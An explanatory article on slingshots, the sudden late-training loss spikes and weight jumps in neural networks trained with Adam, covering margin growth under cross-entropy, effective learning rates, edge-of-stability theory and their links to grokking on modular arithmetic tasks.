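# Slingshots in neural network training: sudden jumps late in training and their effect on generalisation

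## What happens in training after a network has fitted its data?

A slingshot is a sudden jump in the weights of a neural network that comes late in training, when the network already classifies every training example correctly. The weights keep changing after the network reaches this stage, often for hundreds of thousands of steps, and some networks only then begin to classify new examples well. This happens because of how a classifier's error is measured and how the usual training algorithms turn that error into a change of weights.

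### Why the weights keep growing

A classifier takes an input and chooses among K classes. Its last layer multiplies a list of internal numbers, the features, by a matrix of weights, and the result is one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

qₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

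Training also uses a single number to measure how wrong the probabilities are. For classification this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, and 0 when it is 1.

Suppose the correct class is class 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, measure the network's confidence in it by the margin,

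m = z₁ − log(e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

which is the correct logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the others (a smooth version of their maximum). The probability of the correct class is then 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the loss on that example is

log(1 + e^(−m))

When the margin m is 0, the network gives the right answer a probability of one half. As m grows, the loss falls towards zero but never reaches it. Once m is large, each further unit of margin divides the loss by about 2.7.

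A network can raise its margins without learning anything. If it gives three classes logits of 2, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct, the probability of the right answer is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Doubling the last-layer weights doubles the logits to 4, 0 and 0, and the loss drops to 0.036. Multiplying the original weights by five reduces it to 0.00009. The ranking of the classes, and so the prediction, is the same in all three cases. Scaling lowers the loss whenever the correct logit is the largest, because it widens that logit's lead over every other. On an example the network gets wrong, scaling also widens the lead of the wrong class, so this way of lowering the loss is most effective at 100% training accuracy.

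Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, use the term naïve loss minimisation for a change of weights that multiplies all logits by a constant above 1 and lowers the loss. In a network of L layers with ReLU units (which pass positive numbers and zero out negative ones) and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^L. Many other architectures lack this property, but in most of them scaling the last layer alone also scales the logits. After the networks in the study had fitted their data, the cosine similarity between the weight updates and the scaling direction rose as high as 0.9 (1 would mean exact agreement) in the output layers. Squared error, by contrast, sets a target value for each logit, so the loss rises again if a logit overshoots.

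*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the weight norm (the length of the weight vector) grows without limit when gradient descent trains a linear classifier with cross-entropy on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. This happens because the loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights. The norm grows as the logarithm of the number of steps t, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles it, while the loss falls as 1/t. The direction of the weight vector turns even more slowly towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which is one reason why a classifier might improve on new data after its training error has reached zero.

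It is less clear how much of this carries over to deep networks. The theorem covers gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam, which nearly all slingshot experiments use, has a different bias. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out that the weights of networks trained without regularisation often grow much faster than logarithmically, and they attribute much of the excess growth to rounding errors in the loss.

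### Gradient descent, Adam and AdamW

The gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent moves the weights θ a short way downhill at every step t:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

Here η is the learning rate. Full-batch training computes the gradient from all the training data at once, and mini-batch training from a random sample. Either way, the size of the step depends on the size of the gradient, which is tiny late in training. The slope of the loss is q₁ − 1 for the correct logit and qⱼ for each of the others, and these add up to zero. At a margin of 15, the slope for the correct logit is about −3 × 10⁻⁷, so plain gradient descent with an ordinary learning rate hardly changes the weights.

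Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed Adam, an algorithm that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (a) and one of its square (v). Most papers write m for the first, but here m already stands for the margin.

aₜ = β₁ aₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η âₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The second average, v, is the second-moment estimate. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, âₜ = aₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ), which has no practical effect after several thousand steps. The constant ε prevents division by zero. The default settings are η = 10⁻³, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ determine how far back the averages reach. The average v covers roughly the last 1,000 steps when β₂ = 0.999 and roughly the last 50 when β₂ = 0.98, a common choice in the experiments on small arithmetic tasks.

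Weight decay is a standard brake on growing weights: at each step it shrinks every weight by a small fraction. An older method, L2 regularisation, adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, and under plain gradient descent the two amount to the same thing. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that under Adam they differ. The gradient of the penalty goes through Adam's division along with everything else, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the rest. Their variant, AdamW, keeps the shrinking outside the division:

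θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ( âₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λ θₜ₋₁ )

This is the form in common use, though in the original algorithm the decay did not scale with the base learning rate. A typical λ is 0.01, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). Work on arithmetic tasks often uses λ = 1, which at η = 10⁻³ shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step. With λ = 0, AdamW is the same as Adam, so a paper that reports slingshots "with AdamW" may have used no weight decay.

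### Effective learning rate and update size

Adam multiplies the averaged gradient by the effective learning rate, η/(√v + ε). The product is the update size, the distance the weight moves. It is easy to confuse the effective learning rate with the update size when discussing loss spikes, but they can differ by many orders of magnitude. The table gives both for a single weight whose gradient has held steady long enough for the averages to settle, at η = 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁸.

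| Gradient | Effective learning rate | Update size |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 990 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 99,000 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

As the gradient shrinks from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, the effective learning rate rises almost ten-thousandfold, while the update stays close to η. Kingma and Ba intended the update to be unaffected by rescaling all gradients by a constant, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The update shrinks only when the gradient drops below ε. The effective learning rate then approaches its ceiling of η/ε, which Liu and colleagues give as 10⁵ for these settings.

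A network trained with Adam need not slow to the logarithmic pace of gradient descent. Its weights can keep moving by about 10⁻³ per step long after its gradients have become negligible, until the gradients approach ε, the small constant in the denominator of Adam's update.

The cancellation fails when the gradient changes abruptly. If a gradient has been zero for a long time and then appears, v lags behind it, and the first update can be (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate, or 3.2η with the default settings. If the new gradient persists, a catches up faster than v, and the update peaks at about 6.6η after a dozen steps. An increase of this size can matter because it can happen to a great many weights at once.

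### Curvature and the edge of stability

A large effective learning rate does no harm while the gradient stays small. Whether it stays small depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights form a matrix called the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue, often called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

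One weight is enough to see the effect. Let the loss be ½hx², with curvature h and its minimum at x = 0. The slope at x is hx, so a step of gradient descent replaces x by

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh) x

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. The distance shrinks if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means η < 2/h, or equivalently h < 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit with a curvature of 20, for which the largest stable learning rate is 0.1. At η = 0.09 the multiplier is −0.8. Starting from x = 1, the weight goes to −0.8, then 0.64, then −0.51, switching sides at each step as it approaches the minimum. At η = 0.11 the multiplier is −1.2, and the weight goes to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73. After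 twenty steps it is 38 times as far from the minimum as when it started. In a loss with many directions, curvature above 2/η in just one direction is enough to make the weights diverge in this way.

The same paper reports that in real networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there, a regime called the edge of stability. In one run at η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the limit of 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The loss then resumed its fall, with some bumps. With cross-entropy, however, the sharpness usually drops at the very end of training, because the second derivative of log(1 + e^(−m)) approaches zero as the margins grow. Any explanation of slingshots based on high curvature must account for this drop.

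Adam has its own limit. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran it on the one-weight loss ½x², where the curvature is always 1 and so cannot cause any change in the loss's behaviour. The loss fell steadily and then spiked, each time when the effective learning rate reached about 38. They explain that Adam's effective learning rate replaces η, and that averaging the gradient damps the side-to-side hopping, which raises the limit from 2 to 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), or 38 at β₁ = 0.9. With many weights there is no single effective learning rate, so the test uses the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian rescaled weight by weight with 1/(√v + ε). That eigenvalue settles near the limit in the Adam runs that Cohen (2023) presented in *The Optimization Dynamics of Adaptive Gradient Methods*. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, find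 that the curvature along the rescaled gradient follows the limit more closely.

At an effective learning rate of 10⁵, Adam is stable only where the curvature is below 4 × 10⁻⁴. Large margins lower the curvature of the loss, but they also shrink the gradients, which raises the effective learning rate. Stability late in training therefore depends on whether the curvature falls faster than the effective learning rate rises.

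### Grokking

A network's accuracy on unseen examples usually rises with its training accuracy and stops improving soon after the network has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that some networks' accuracy on unseen examples rose from chance level to near perfect long after they had stopped making errors on the training data. They named this delayed rise grokking.

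Power and colleagues used small tables of arithmetic as tasks. In division modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, and a typical equation is 5 ÷ 3 = 34, because 34 × 3 is 102, which is 5 more than 97. The network receives the left-hand side and has to output the answer. Each number is represented as an abstract symbol, with no digits or order, so the network has to learn the table's structure from the equations alone. The full table has 9,312 entries, of which a random half were used for training and the rest for testing. The model was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters.

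In the best-known example of delayed generalisation, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. With more training data the delay shrinks or disappears, and weight decay more than halves the amount of data a network needs to generalise. Prieto and colleagues' main experiments use addition modulo 113, with 40% of the addition table for training and 60% for testing. When they coded each number as a random string of 14 bits instead of a separate symbol, which makes memorising harder, training and test accuracy rose together, so modular arithmetic does not by itself cause the delay.

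The million-step run used Adam with no weight decay, so it is hard to explain by the slow growth of margins. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that gradient descent on cross-entropy without weight decay would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) reused the division task with almost the same settings and recorded the last layer's norm throughout training. The norm grew in bursts separated by slingshots, rather than slowly as the logarithm of time.

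## What is a slingshot, and how was it found?

Thilak and colleagues at Apple found slingshots in 2022 while looking for the cause of grokking. The theory of linear classifiers suggested that a network might simply need a very long time to generalise. To test this, they tracked the norm of the last layer's weights during training. The norm switched sharply between rapid growth and flat stretches rather than rising smoothly, and the training loss shot up around each switch.

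### The cycle in the division run

Their main example is a two-layer transformer with a width of 128, four attention heads and about 450,000 parameters, which learned division modulo 97. They trained it using Adam (η = 10⁻³, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.98, ε = 10⁻⁸) with no weight decay and mini-batches of 512 equations, so one pass through half of the division table takes ten steps.

Training accuracy was high by about step 300, after some 30 passes through the training data. Test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000, or 10,000 passes. Meanwhile, the test loss fell at first, rose again, and eventually dropped rapidly to zero. The rise would be expected if the last layer was growing, because that also makes the network more confident in its wrong answers.

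A cycle begins some time after the network has fitted its training data. The last-layer norm grows rapidly, the training loss stays low, and the features hardly change from one step to the next. Much of the change in this phase is probably the scaling of logits that Prieto and colleagues measured. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) similarly reports that between two slingshots the gradient is almost zero and the weights change little at each step, although the loss curves very strongly in one direction.

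The growth ends abruptly. The network misclassifies training examples it had been getting right, and the training loss spikes. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments, the loss at a spike returned to the level of random guessing, which is log 97, or about 4.6, for 97 equally likely answers. Around the same time, the features in both layers of the transformer change rapidly.

The norm then levels off. During this plateau, the training loss fluctuates wildly and the features keep changing, until the norm starts to grow again. Thilak and colleagues list the cause of the plateau as an open question. One plausible reason is that scaling up the logits lowers the loss less once the network makes mistakes on its training data.

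Thilak and colleagues define a slingshot as one cycle, from the start of norm growth to the plateau. A single run typically contains several. Test accuracy often jumps at the transition from growth to plateau. In Liu and colleagues' division run, every loss spike came with a jump in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps.

### Measuring the change in the features

The observation that features freeze and then move rests on a simple ratio. If hₜ is the output of one transformer layer after step t, the feature change is

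‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖ / ‖hₜ‖

A value of 0.01 means that the features moved by 1% of their length in one step. Thilak and colleagues plotted this ratio for each layer from step 10,000 onwards. It was low while the norm grew, rose sharply at the break, and showed further movement during the plateau.

The ratio doesn't show whether features change direction or only get longer. It also covers one step at a time, so it can miss a slow drift. Features that grow by 0.01% per step look frozen, but after 10,000 steps they are 2.7 times as long. Liu and colleagues later found that the average feature vector grows exponentially in the run-up to a spike, so it is only safe to call features frozen over a single step.

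### Why the name, and how far the weights travel

The name comes from a guess about the cause. Thilak and colleagues supposed that the norm grows until the loss surface becomes sharply curved, at which point small gradients are amplified and fling the weights into a different region, as a slingshot flings a projectile. They distinguished slingshots from the catapult, a single loss spike that plain gradient descent produces early in training when the learning rate is large. Slingshots recur, come late in training, and appeared in their experiments only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

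To find out how far a slingshot throws the network, they compared the weights w at step t with the weights at the start of training, using the cosine distance:

d = 1 − (wₜ · w₀) / (‖wₜ‖ ‖w₀‖)

The distance is 0 if the weights point in their original direction and 1 if they have turned by a right angle. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the distance, so it does not measure the kind of growth that dominates the first phase of the cycle. They calculated it separately for the last layer and for the earlier layers, on modular addition, multiplication and division.

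The last layer turned away from its starting direction faster than the earlier layers did. The earlier layers, which compute the features, turned much further in runs with slingshots than in runs without them. Thilak and colleagues suggest that this movement may eventually help the network generalise.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups also differed in Adam's constant ε. It was 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁷ in the runs with slingshots and 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴ in those without. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶, Adam moves a weight by 99% of the learning rate at each step when ε is 10⁻⁸, but by only 1% when ε is 10⁻⁴. Late in training, a network with a large ε would therefore travel less even if slingshots had no effect on distance.

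### The claim about grokking

The strongest claim in the 2022 preprint is that, without explicit regularisation, grokking "almost exclusively happens at the onset of Slingshots, and is absent without it". This wording is slightly inconsistent, because "almost exclusively" allows exceptions and "is absent without it" does not. The main evidence is a set of division runs with different values of ε, in which only the networks that had slingshots grokked.

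*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) concludes that slingshots are unnecessary for grokking when training includes weight decay or some other regularisation. It reports pronounced slingshots in two-layer transformers, but many of its one-layer transformers grokked without any.

Thilak and colleagues report a related case in their appendix. They divided the last layer's weights and the features by their lengths, so that neither could grow, and divided the resulting scores by a constant, the temperature. With a temperature of 0.25, the division network still generalised late, and its training remained stable. This shows that a network can grok without a slingshot, but it does not contradict the claim, because fixing the lengths is itself an explicit control on the norm.

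In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, capping the size of the gradient made the spikes smaller and slowed generalisation but did not prevent it. Some spikes remained visible, so this is not an example of grokking without slingshots. The slowdown is compatible with the idea that large spikes speed up generalisation, but capping the gradient may also slow learning in other ways.

The claim changed during publication. Thilak and colleagues presented the work under its original title at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022, and the journal version, *The Slingshot Effect*, appeared in April 2024. Its title doesn't mention grokking, and its abstract opens with Adam instead. According to Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2024), grokking happens "predominantly" at the onset of slingshots, rather than "almost exclusively" as they had written earlier. The preprint's abstract also described the bias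 of adaptive optimisers as "surprising and useful", but they dropped "useful" from the journal's.

However, the journal version broadened one claim. The 2022 preprint restricted it to training without explicit regularisation, whereas the journal abstract says that grokking is absent without slingshots, "even in the absence of explicit regularization". Read literally, this includes regularised networks, and the one-layer transformers with weight decay are counterexamples, so the evidence can support only the narrower 2022 wording.

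### The problem of definition

Thilak and colleagues gave no rigorous definition of a slingshot. They explain in their preprint that they had no satisfactory theory of the phenomenon and removed their attempts at a mathematical definition because these would only distract. They set no minimum for the growth of the norm or the height of the spike, and no test for when a curve counts as flat. Later researchers have had to choose their own criteria, which do not always identify the same events.

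The shape of the norm curve depends on the network. Liu and colleagues trained a fully connected network with and without layer normalisation just before the last layer. Layer normalisation rescales the features of each example to a standard size. The last-layer norm rose in steps, as Thilak and colleagues had described, when the network included layer normalisation. Without it, the norm grew continuously, although the loss still spiked.

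Their explanation is that layer normalisation separates direction from size. The features cannot get longer, so the network first lowers its loss by improving the angles between features and weights, then increases the last layer's norm once the angles settle. In Thilak and colleagues' experiments, the norm of one image network without normalisation sometimes even fell. Strictly requiring a norm plateau would therefore exclude some networks with obvious late spikes. Liu and colleagues used loss spikes to identify which networks have slingshots.

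Barron and colleagues describe slingshots without mentioning the norm, as an alternation between flat stretches of near-zero loss and sudden loss spikes that coincide with jumps in test accuracy. Thilak and colleagues use "plateau" for a period when the norm is flat and the loss fluctuates wildly, whereas Barron and colleagues use it for a period when the loss is flat, which in the division run is when the norm grows. Barron and colleagues also call some spikes that lower test accuracy slingshots, so the link to rising accuracy is loose.

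*The slingshot helps with learning*, a LessWrong post, gives an explicit numerical rule for identifying slingshots in a small network with one hidden layer. The network receives strings of 40 bits and must learn whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, without being told which three matter. A slingshot begins when the training loss, having dropped below 0.01, rises above 0.1, and it ends when the loss falls back below 0.01. The post calls these limits arbitrary and doesn't check whether other limits would change its results. This rule is easy to apply to a hundred runs, but it will also count a late loss spike with another cause.

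The order of events also differs in these runs. In the division run, the norm grows before the spike and stops growing around it. In the LessWrong experiments, which used AdamW with its default weight decay, the norm jumps during the spike. The post also reports that attempts to produce slingshots failed with plain Adam or with weight decay set to zero, the conditions of the division run. It suggests that several different instabilities late in training may look alike on a loss plot.

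## How can Adam's effective learning rate rise and collapse in cycles?

Adam's effective learning rate, η/(√v + ε), rises when gradients stay small long enough for v, the running average of squared gradients, to shrink. It collapses when a large gradient sharply increases v. Several explanations of slingshots rely on this cycle but differ on what makes the gradient large again: a loss surface too sharply curved for Adam's steps, a delay in v's response, or weight decay that pushes the network out of a flat region.

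### How far v can fall

Suppose the gradient for one weight drops to zero. Each step then multiplies v by β₂, and so √v by √β₂. With β₂ = 0.98, the value used in the division run, √v shrinks by about 1% per step. The table starts from √v = 10⁻³, with η = 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁸.

| Steps with zero gradient | √v | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 1 |
| 456 | 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
| 912 | 10⁻⁷ | 9,100 |
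| 1,140 | 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 |

In the division run, 1,140 steps are 114 passes through the training data, a small part of a run of several hundred thousand steps. With the default β₂ of 0.999, the same fall takes about 23,000 steps.

A high effective learning rate moves nothing while the gradient is zero. Now let the gradient return with a constant value g, far above ε. After k steps the averages are a = (1 − β₁ᵏ)g and v = (1 − β₂ᵏ)g², so g cancels and the update size is

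η (1 − β₁ᵏ) / √(1 − β₂ᵏ)

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.98, the update size is 0.71η at the first step and 1.52η at the tenth. It peaks soon after that and drifts back towards η. The effective learning rate collapses much faster. If g is 10⁻³, the first step raises √v from 10⁻⁸ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, and the effective learning rate drops from 50,000 to 7.

An update of 1.5η is dangerous only when many weights make it at the same time. In ordinary training, gradients often change sign, so positive and negative values largely cancel in a. If a gradient flips sign at every step, a settles at about 5% of the gradient's size, and the weight moves by only 0.05η. After a long stretch of near-zero gradients, a has nothing to cancel the new gradient, so every weight whose gradient is well above ε moves by about 0.71η in the first step, whether that gradient is 10⁻⁵ or 1. If all 450,000 weights of the division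 network did this together, the total displacement would have length 0.47. After ten steps with steady gradients, it would be 8.5.

### The curvature hypothesis

Thilak and colleagues supposed that the loss surface becomes too curved for Adam. They illustrated the idea with a quadratic loss and a version of Adam without either running average:

x ← x − η g / (|g| + ε)

The division acts on each weight separately. The loss is ½xᵀAx + Bᵀx + C, where A is a symmetric matrix of curvatures with positive eigenvalues, and its minimum is at x* = −A⁻¹B. If e = x − x* is the distance from the minimum, the gradient Ax + B equals Ae. Subtracting x* from both sides of the update gives a recursion for the error:

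e ← (I − ηDA) e

Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with an entry 1/(|gᵢ| + ε) for each weight i. For a single weight with curvature h, the step multiplies the error by

1 − ηh / (|g| + ε)

The error shrinks if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires ηh < 2(|g| + ε). The requirement is strictest where the gradient is zero. A curvature below 2ε/η therefore guarantees convergence from any starting point. With many weights the condition becomes

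‖A‖ < 2ε/η

where ‖A‖ is the largest eigenvalue of A. Thilak and colleagues call the map a contraction under this condition. Strictly, the error can lengthen in a single step when the weights interact, but the loss still falls at every step, so convergence follows anyway.

At η = 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the curvature limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵. For plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, it is 2,000. Cohen and colleagues found that gradient descent raises the curvature to its limit. From this finding and the gap between the two limits, Thilak and colleagues hypothesised that training with a small ε must reach an exceptionally flat minimum, and that a slingshot follows when it doesn't.

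If so, raising ε should loosen the restriction and remove the slingshots. In their division runs, smaller values of ε produced more cycles and earlier grokking. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the quadratic model guarantees convergence up to a curvature of 0.02, and the network had no slingshots and showed no sign of generalisation after 500,000 steps. However, ε also caps the effective learning rate at η/ε, so this result fits almost any explanation that involves Adam's denominator.

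The quadratic model also doesn't produce a spike. When a weight whose curvature is above the limit overshoots the minimum, its gradient grows, which increases the denominator in the same step and returns the multiplier to a safe size. The weight ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum, never more than η/2 away. With a curvature of 1 and η = 10⁻³, the loss in this state is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The model accounts for a network that cannot settle, but not for one whose loss jumps to the level of random guessing. It leaves out Adam's memory and any change in curvature as the weights move.

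Thilak and colleagues did measure curvature in their transformers, along the direction u of each update:

uᵀHu / ‖u‖²

where H is the Hessian. On modular addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, this quantity peaked briefly whenever the last-layer norm levelled off, then settled back. The timing fits the hypothesis, but it would fit others too. For a single example with margin m, the second derivative of the loss is 0.25 at m = 0 and about 3 × 10⁻⁷ at m = 15. Anything that makes a network misclassify its training data will therefore tend to raise the curvature, so a peak during a spike may be a consequence of it. A rise in curvature before the loss moved would be better evidence of a cause.

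Independent work gives some support to the idea that Adam reaches sharply curved regions. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that adaptive methods keep advancing into high-curvature regions that block gradient descent, as their denominators adjust. But this describes training that stays near Adam's stability limit, and a slingshot goes far beyond it. Thilak and colleagues still called for a revised theoretical analysis in the 2024 journal version of their slingshot paper.

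### When v lags behind the gradient

Bai and colleagues attribute the cycles to v. One of their runs on the one-weight loss ½x², with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, shows why Adam doesn't lower the effective learning rate in time once it passes the limit of 38.

As the weight approaches the minimum, its gradient shrinks faster than v can, so the effective learning rate rises and passes the limit at step 782. From then on the weight overshoots by more at each step, and its gradient grows. The growing gradient eventually raises v and brings the effective learning rate down again, but this takes time because Adam multiplies each new squared gradient by only 1 − β₂, or 0.01, before adding it to v, and at this point the gradient is tiny compared with √v. For 63 more steps, v goes on shrinking almost exactly as it would with no gradient.

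Over those 63 steps √v falls by about 27%, which raises the effective learning rate from the stability limit of 38 to about 52. Even a small excess over the limit compounds at every step. In the recursion for Adam with momentum, the displacement from the minimum is multiplied at each step by −1 when the effective learning rate is 38, by −1.5 at 40 and by −3 at 52, so by the end the distance is tripling every step. At step 845 the gradient becomes large enough to raise v. The effective learning rate then drops below the limit, the loss falls, and the cycle can begin again.

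For this loss with β₁ = 0, Bai and colleagues prove that the cycle must occur if β₂ is close enough to 1. They also prove that gradually lowering the learning rate, in proportion to the step number raised to a power between −1 and 0, does not keep Adam stable if β₂ is close enough to 1. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, however, v tracks the squared gradient closely, and the weight then oscillates near the limit without a spike.

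Adagrad, an older adaptive method, divides the learning rate by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. This sum never shrinks, so the effective learning rate can only fall. Thilak and colleagues found no slingshots with Adagrad but did find them with RMSProp, which is essentially Adam with β₁ = 0. We would expect this result if slingshots need a v that can decay.

A control run also rules out rounding as the cause of the spikes on ½x². With ε raised to 10⁻³, which kept the effective learning rate from exceeding the limit, the loss fell smoothly to 10⁻³⁰⁰.

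### Curvature in the direction of the gradient

A network has many directions, and curvature above the limit in one of them need not raise the loss. Bai and colleagues therefore use the curvature along the gradient. A gradient descent step of −ηg changes the loss by approximately

−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of the surface bending upwards. The loss rises when the cost is larger than the gain:

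gᵀHg / ‖g‖² > 2/η

For Adam they replace H with a rescaled Hessian,

Ĥ = (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) · DH

where D now has the entries 1/(√v + ε) and the fraction accounts for momentum.

One test of the criterion used a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, trained with Adam to fit sin(x) + sin(4x). The largest eigenvalue of Ĥ exceeded the limit at ten time steps, but the loss spiked only seven times, and only when the curvature along the gradient was also above the limit. In a wider network fitted to a function of 50 variables, the largest eigenvalue crossed the limit at step 179, but the spike began at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient crossed it too. The ordinary Hessian's largest eigenvalue had levelled off early in the run, so most of the rise in Ĥ's largest eigenvalue came from the shrinking of v.

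Raising ε to 0.1 at step 184 eliminated that spike. This is stronger evidence than the match in timing, because it changed only Adam's denominator. It does not establish that the lag in v caused the spike, though, since a larger ε should reduce any instability that depends on large steps.

Bai and colleagues also trained a transformer of about 10 million parameters to predict the next token in synthetic sequences. Its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for the embedding weights and some of the attention weights was multiplied by 0.999003 at each step, almost exactly the β₂ of 0.999. The random choice of training examples made the curvature noisy, so they used the lowest of three consecutive values, which exceeded the limit at all seven spikes. They chose this measure to deal with the noise in such runs, so a fresh set of runs would be a fairer test. The criterion also matched a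 spike they examined in detail in a language model with 187 million parameters.

It is uncertain how many slingshots this mechanism explains. One of the networks with spikes was an image classifier trained on squared error, which does not push the logits towards infinity. So the lag can cause spikes without the endless growth of the last layer that defines the slingshot cycle. Bai and colleagues' proof covers only one weight, and they expect curvature and the lag in v to act together in large networks.

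### Why crossing the limit is not enough

Bai and colleagues call the lag in v a "blind spot" in their summary for general readers, while Fong and Yang treat the same average as a stabiliser. Above the stability limit, gradients grow, so v rises and the steps shrink. Below the limit, gradients shrink, so v falls and the steps lengthen. This negative feedback pushes Adam towards the limit from both sides.

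They measure the curvature in the rescaled direction that Adam actually follows, which they call the active curvature W. It includes the learning rate and the correction for momentum, so the limit is always 2. For Adam without momentum, they derive an exact expression for the change in the loss over one step:

½η (gᵀDg) (W − 2)

The first two factors are positive, so the loss rises if and only if W exceeds 2. This holds for any twice-differentiable loss, provided W is a weighted average of the curvature along the whole step. Bai and colleagues' criterion uses the curvature at the start of the step, so it is only approximate.

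The largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian can stay far above the limit without destabilising training. If a weight's gradient is exactly zero, its v decays towards zero and its rescaled curvature rises to the maximum set by ε, but the weight never moves. Fong and Yang also found that, on a quadratic loss, a weight updated with momentum can keep approaching the minimum while the curvature is above the limit, because its momentum points towards the minimum.

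W can also stay close to the limit of 2 for long stretches, as it did in full-batch runs with image classifiers and GPT-2 medium, an older language model. Successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, while the loss often kept falling smoothly. Averaging the weights from successive steps cancelled much of the resulting back-and-forth movement.

A stability-based explanation of slingshots therefore has to account for why the feedback sometimes fails by a wide margin. The lag in v is a reasonable answer, because delayed feedback tends to overshoot. If the lag is the cause, β₂ matters a great deal, and its right value depends on β₁, because the two averages have to respond at compatible speeds.

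### The steep walls of a confident classifier

Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, mapped this dependence. They trained six kinds of network, including a one-layer transformer on division modulo 53, with many combinations of β₁ and β₂, and recorded where large spikes recurred. For the division network, the boundary of the region with spikes was approximately

1 − β₂ = 2.21 (1 − β₁)^0.92

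and for the one-weight quadratic loss it was

1 − β₂ = 15.6 (1 − β₁)^3.07

Spikes occur when β₂ is above the boundary value. At β₁ = 0.9, these formulas give a boundary of 0.73 for the division network and 0.987 for the quadratic loss. The earlier slingshot experiments on division modulo 97 used β₂ = 0.98. That setting should give no recurring spikes on a quadratic loss, but it is well above the boundary for the division network in Tang and colleagues' study. The delay in v can still be part of the cause, but the quadratic model predicts the wrong conditions for spikes.

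One explanation for the difference is the shape of the cross-entropy loss once a network is confident. A spike can occur despite the loss's tiny curvature at the minimum because the flat area there is very narrow. If a weight change of size s lowers one example's margin from m to m − a·s, where a is how fast the margin responds, that example's loss rises from about e^(−m) to e^(−m + a·s). A quadratic approximation works only while a·s is small.

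If two training examples each have a margin of 17, their total loss is 8 × 10⁻⁸. If a step then lowers one margin by 20 and raises the other by 20, the quadratic approximation gives a loss of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the actual loss is 3.05 because the network now misclassifies one of the examples. A stability test based on the curvature at the starting point would give little indication of this increase.

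Tang and colleagues call the flat area the core and the steep rise around it the wall. They measured both in their division network just before a spike, along the direction of Adam's rescaled gradient. The loss rose roughly as the distance to the power 2.2 in the core and 10.9 on the wall. The core was about as wide as a typical update, so an ordinary step could carry the network onto the wall. The core narrows during training, which would help to explain why spikes can appear late even at a constant learning rate.

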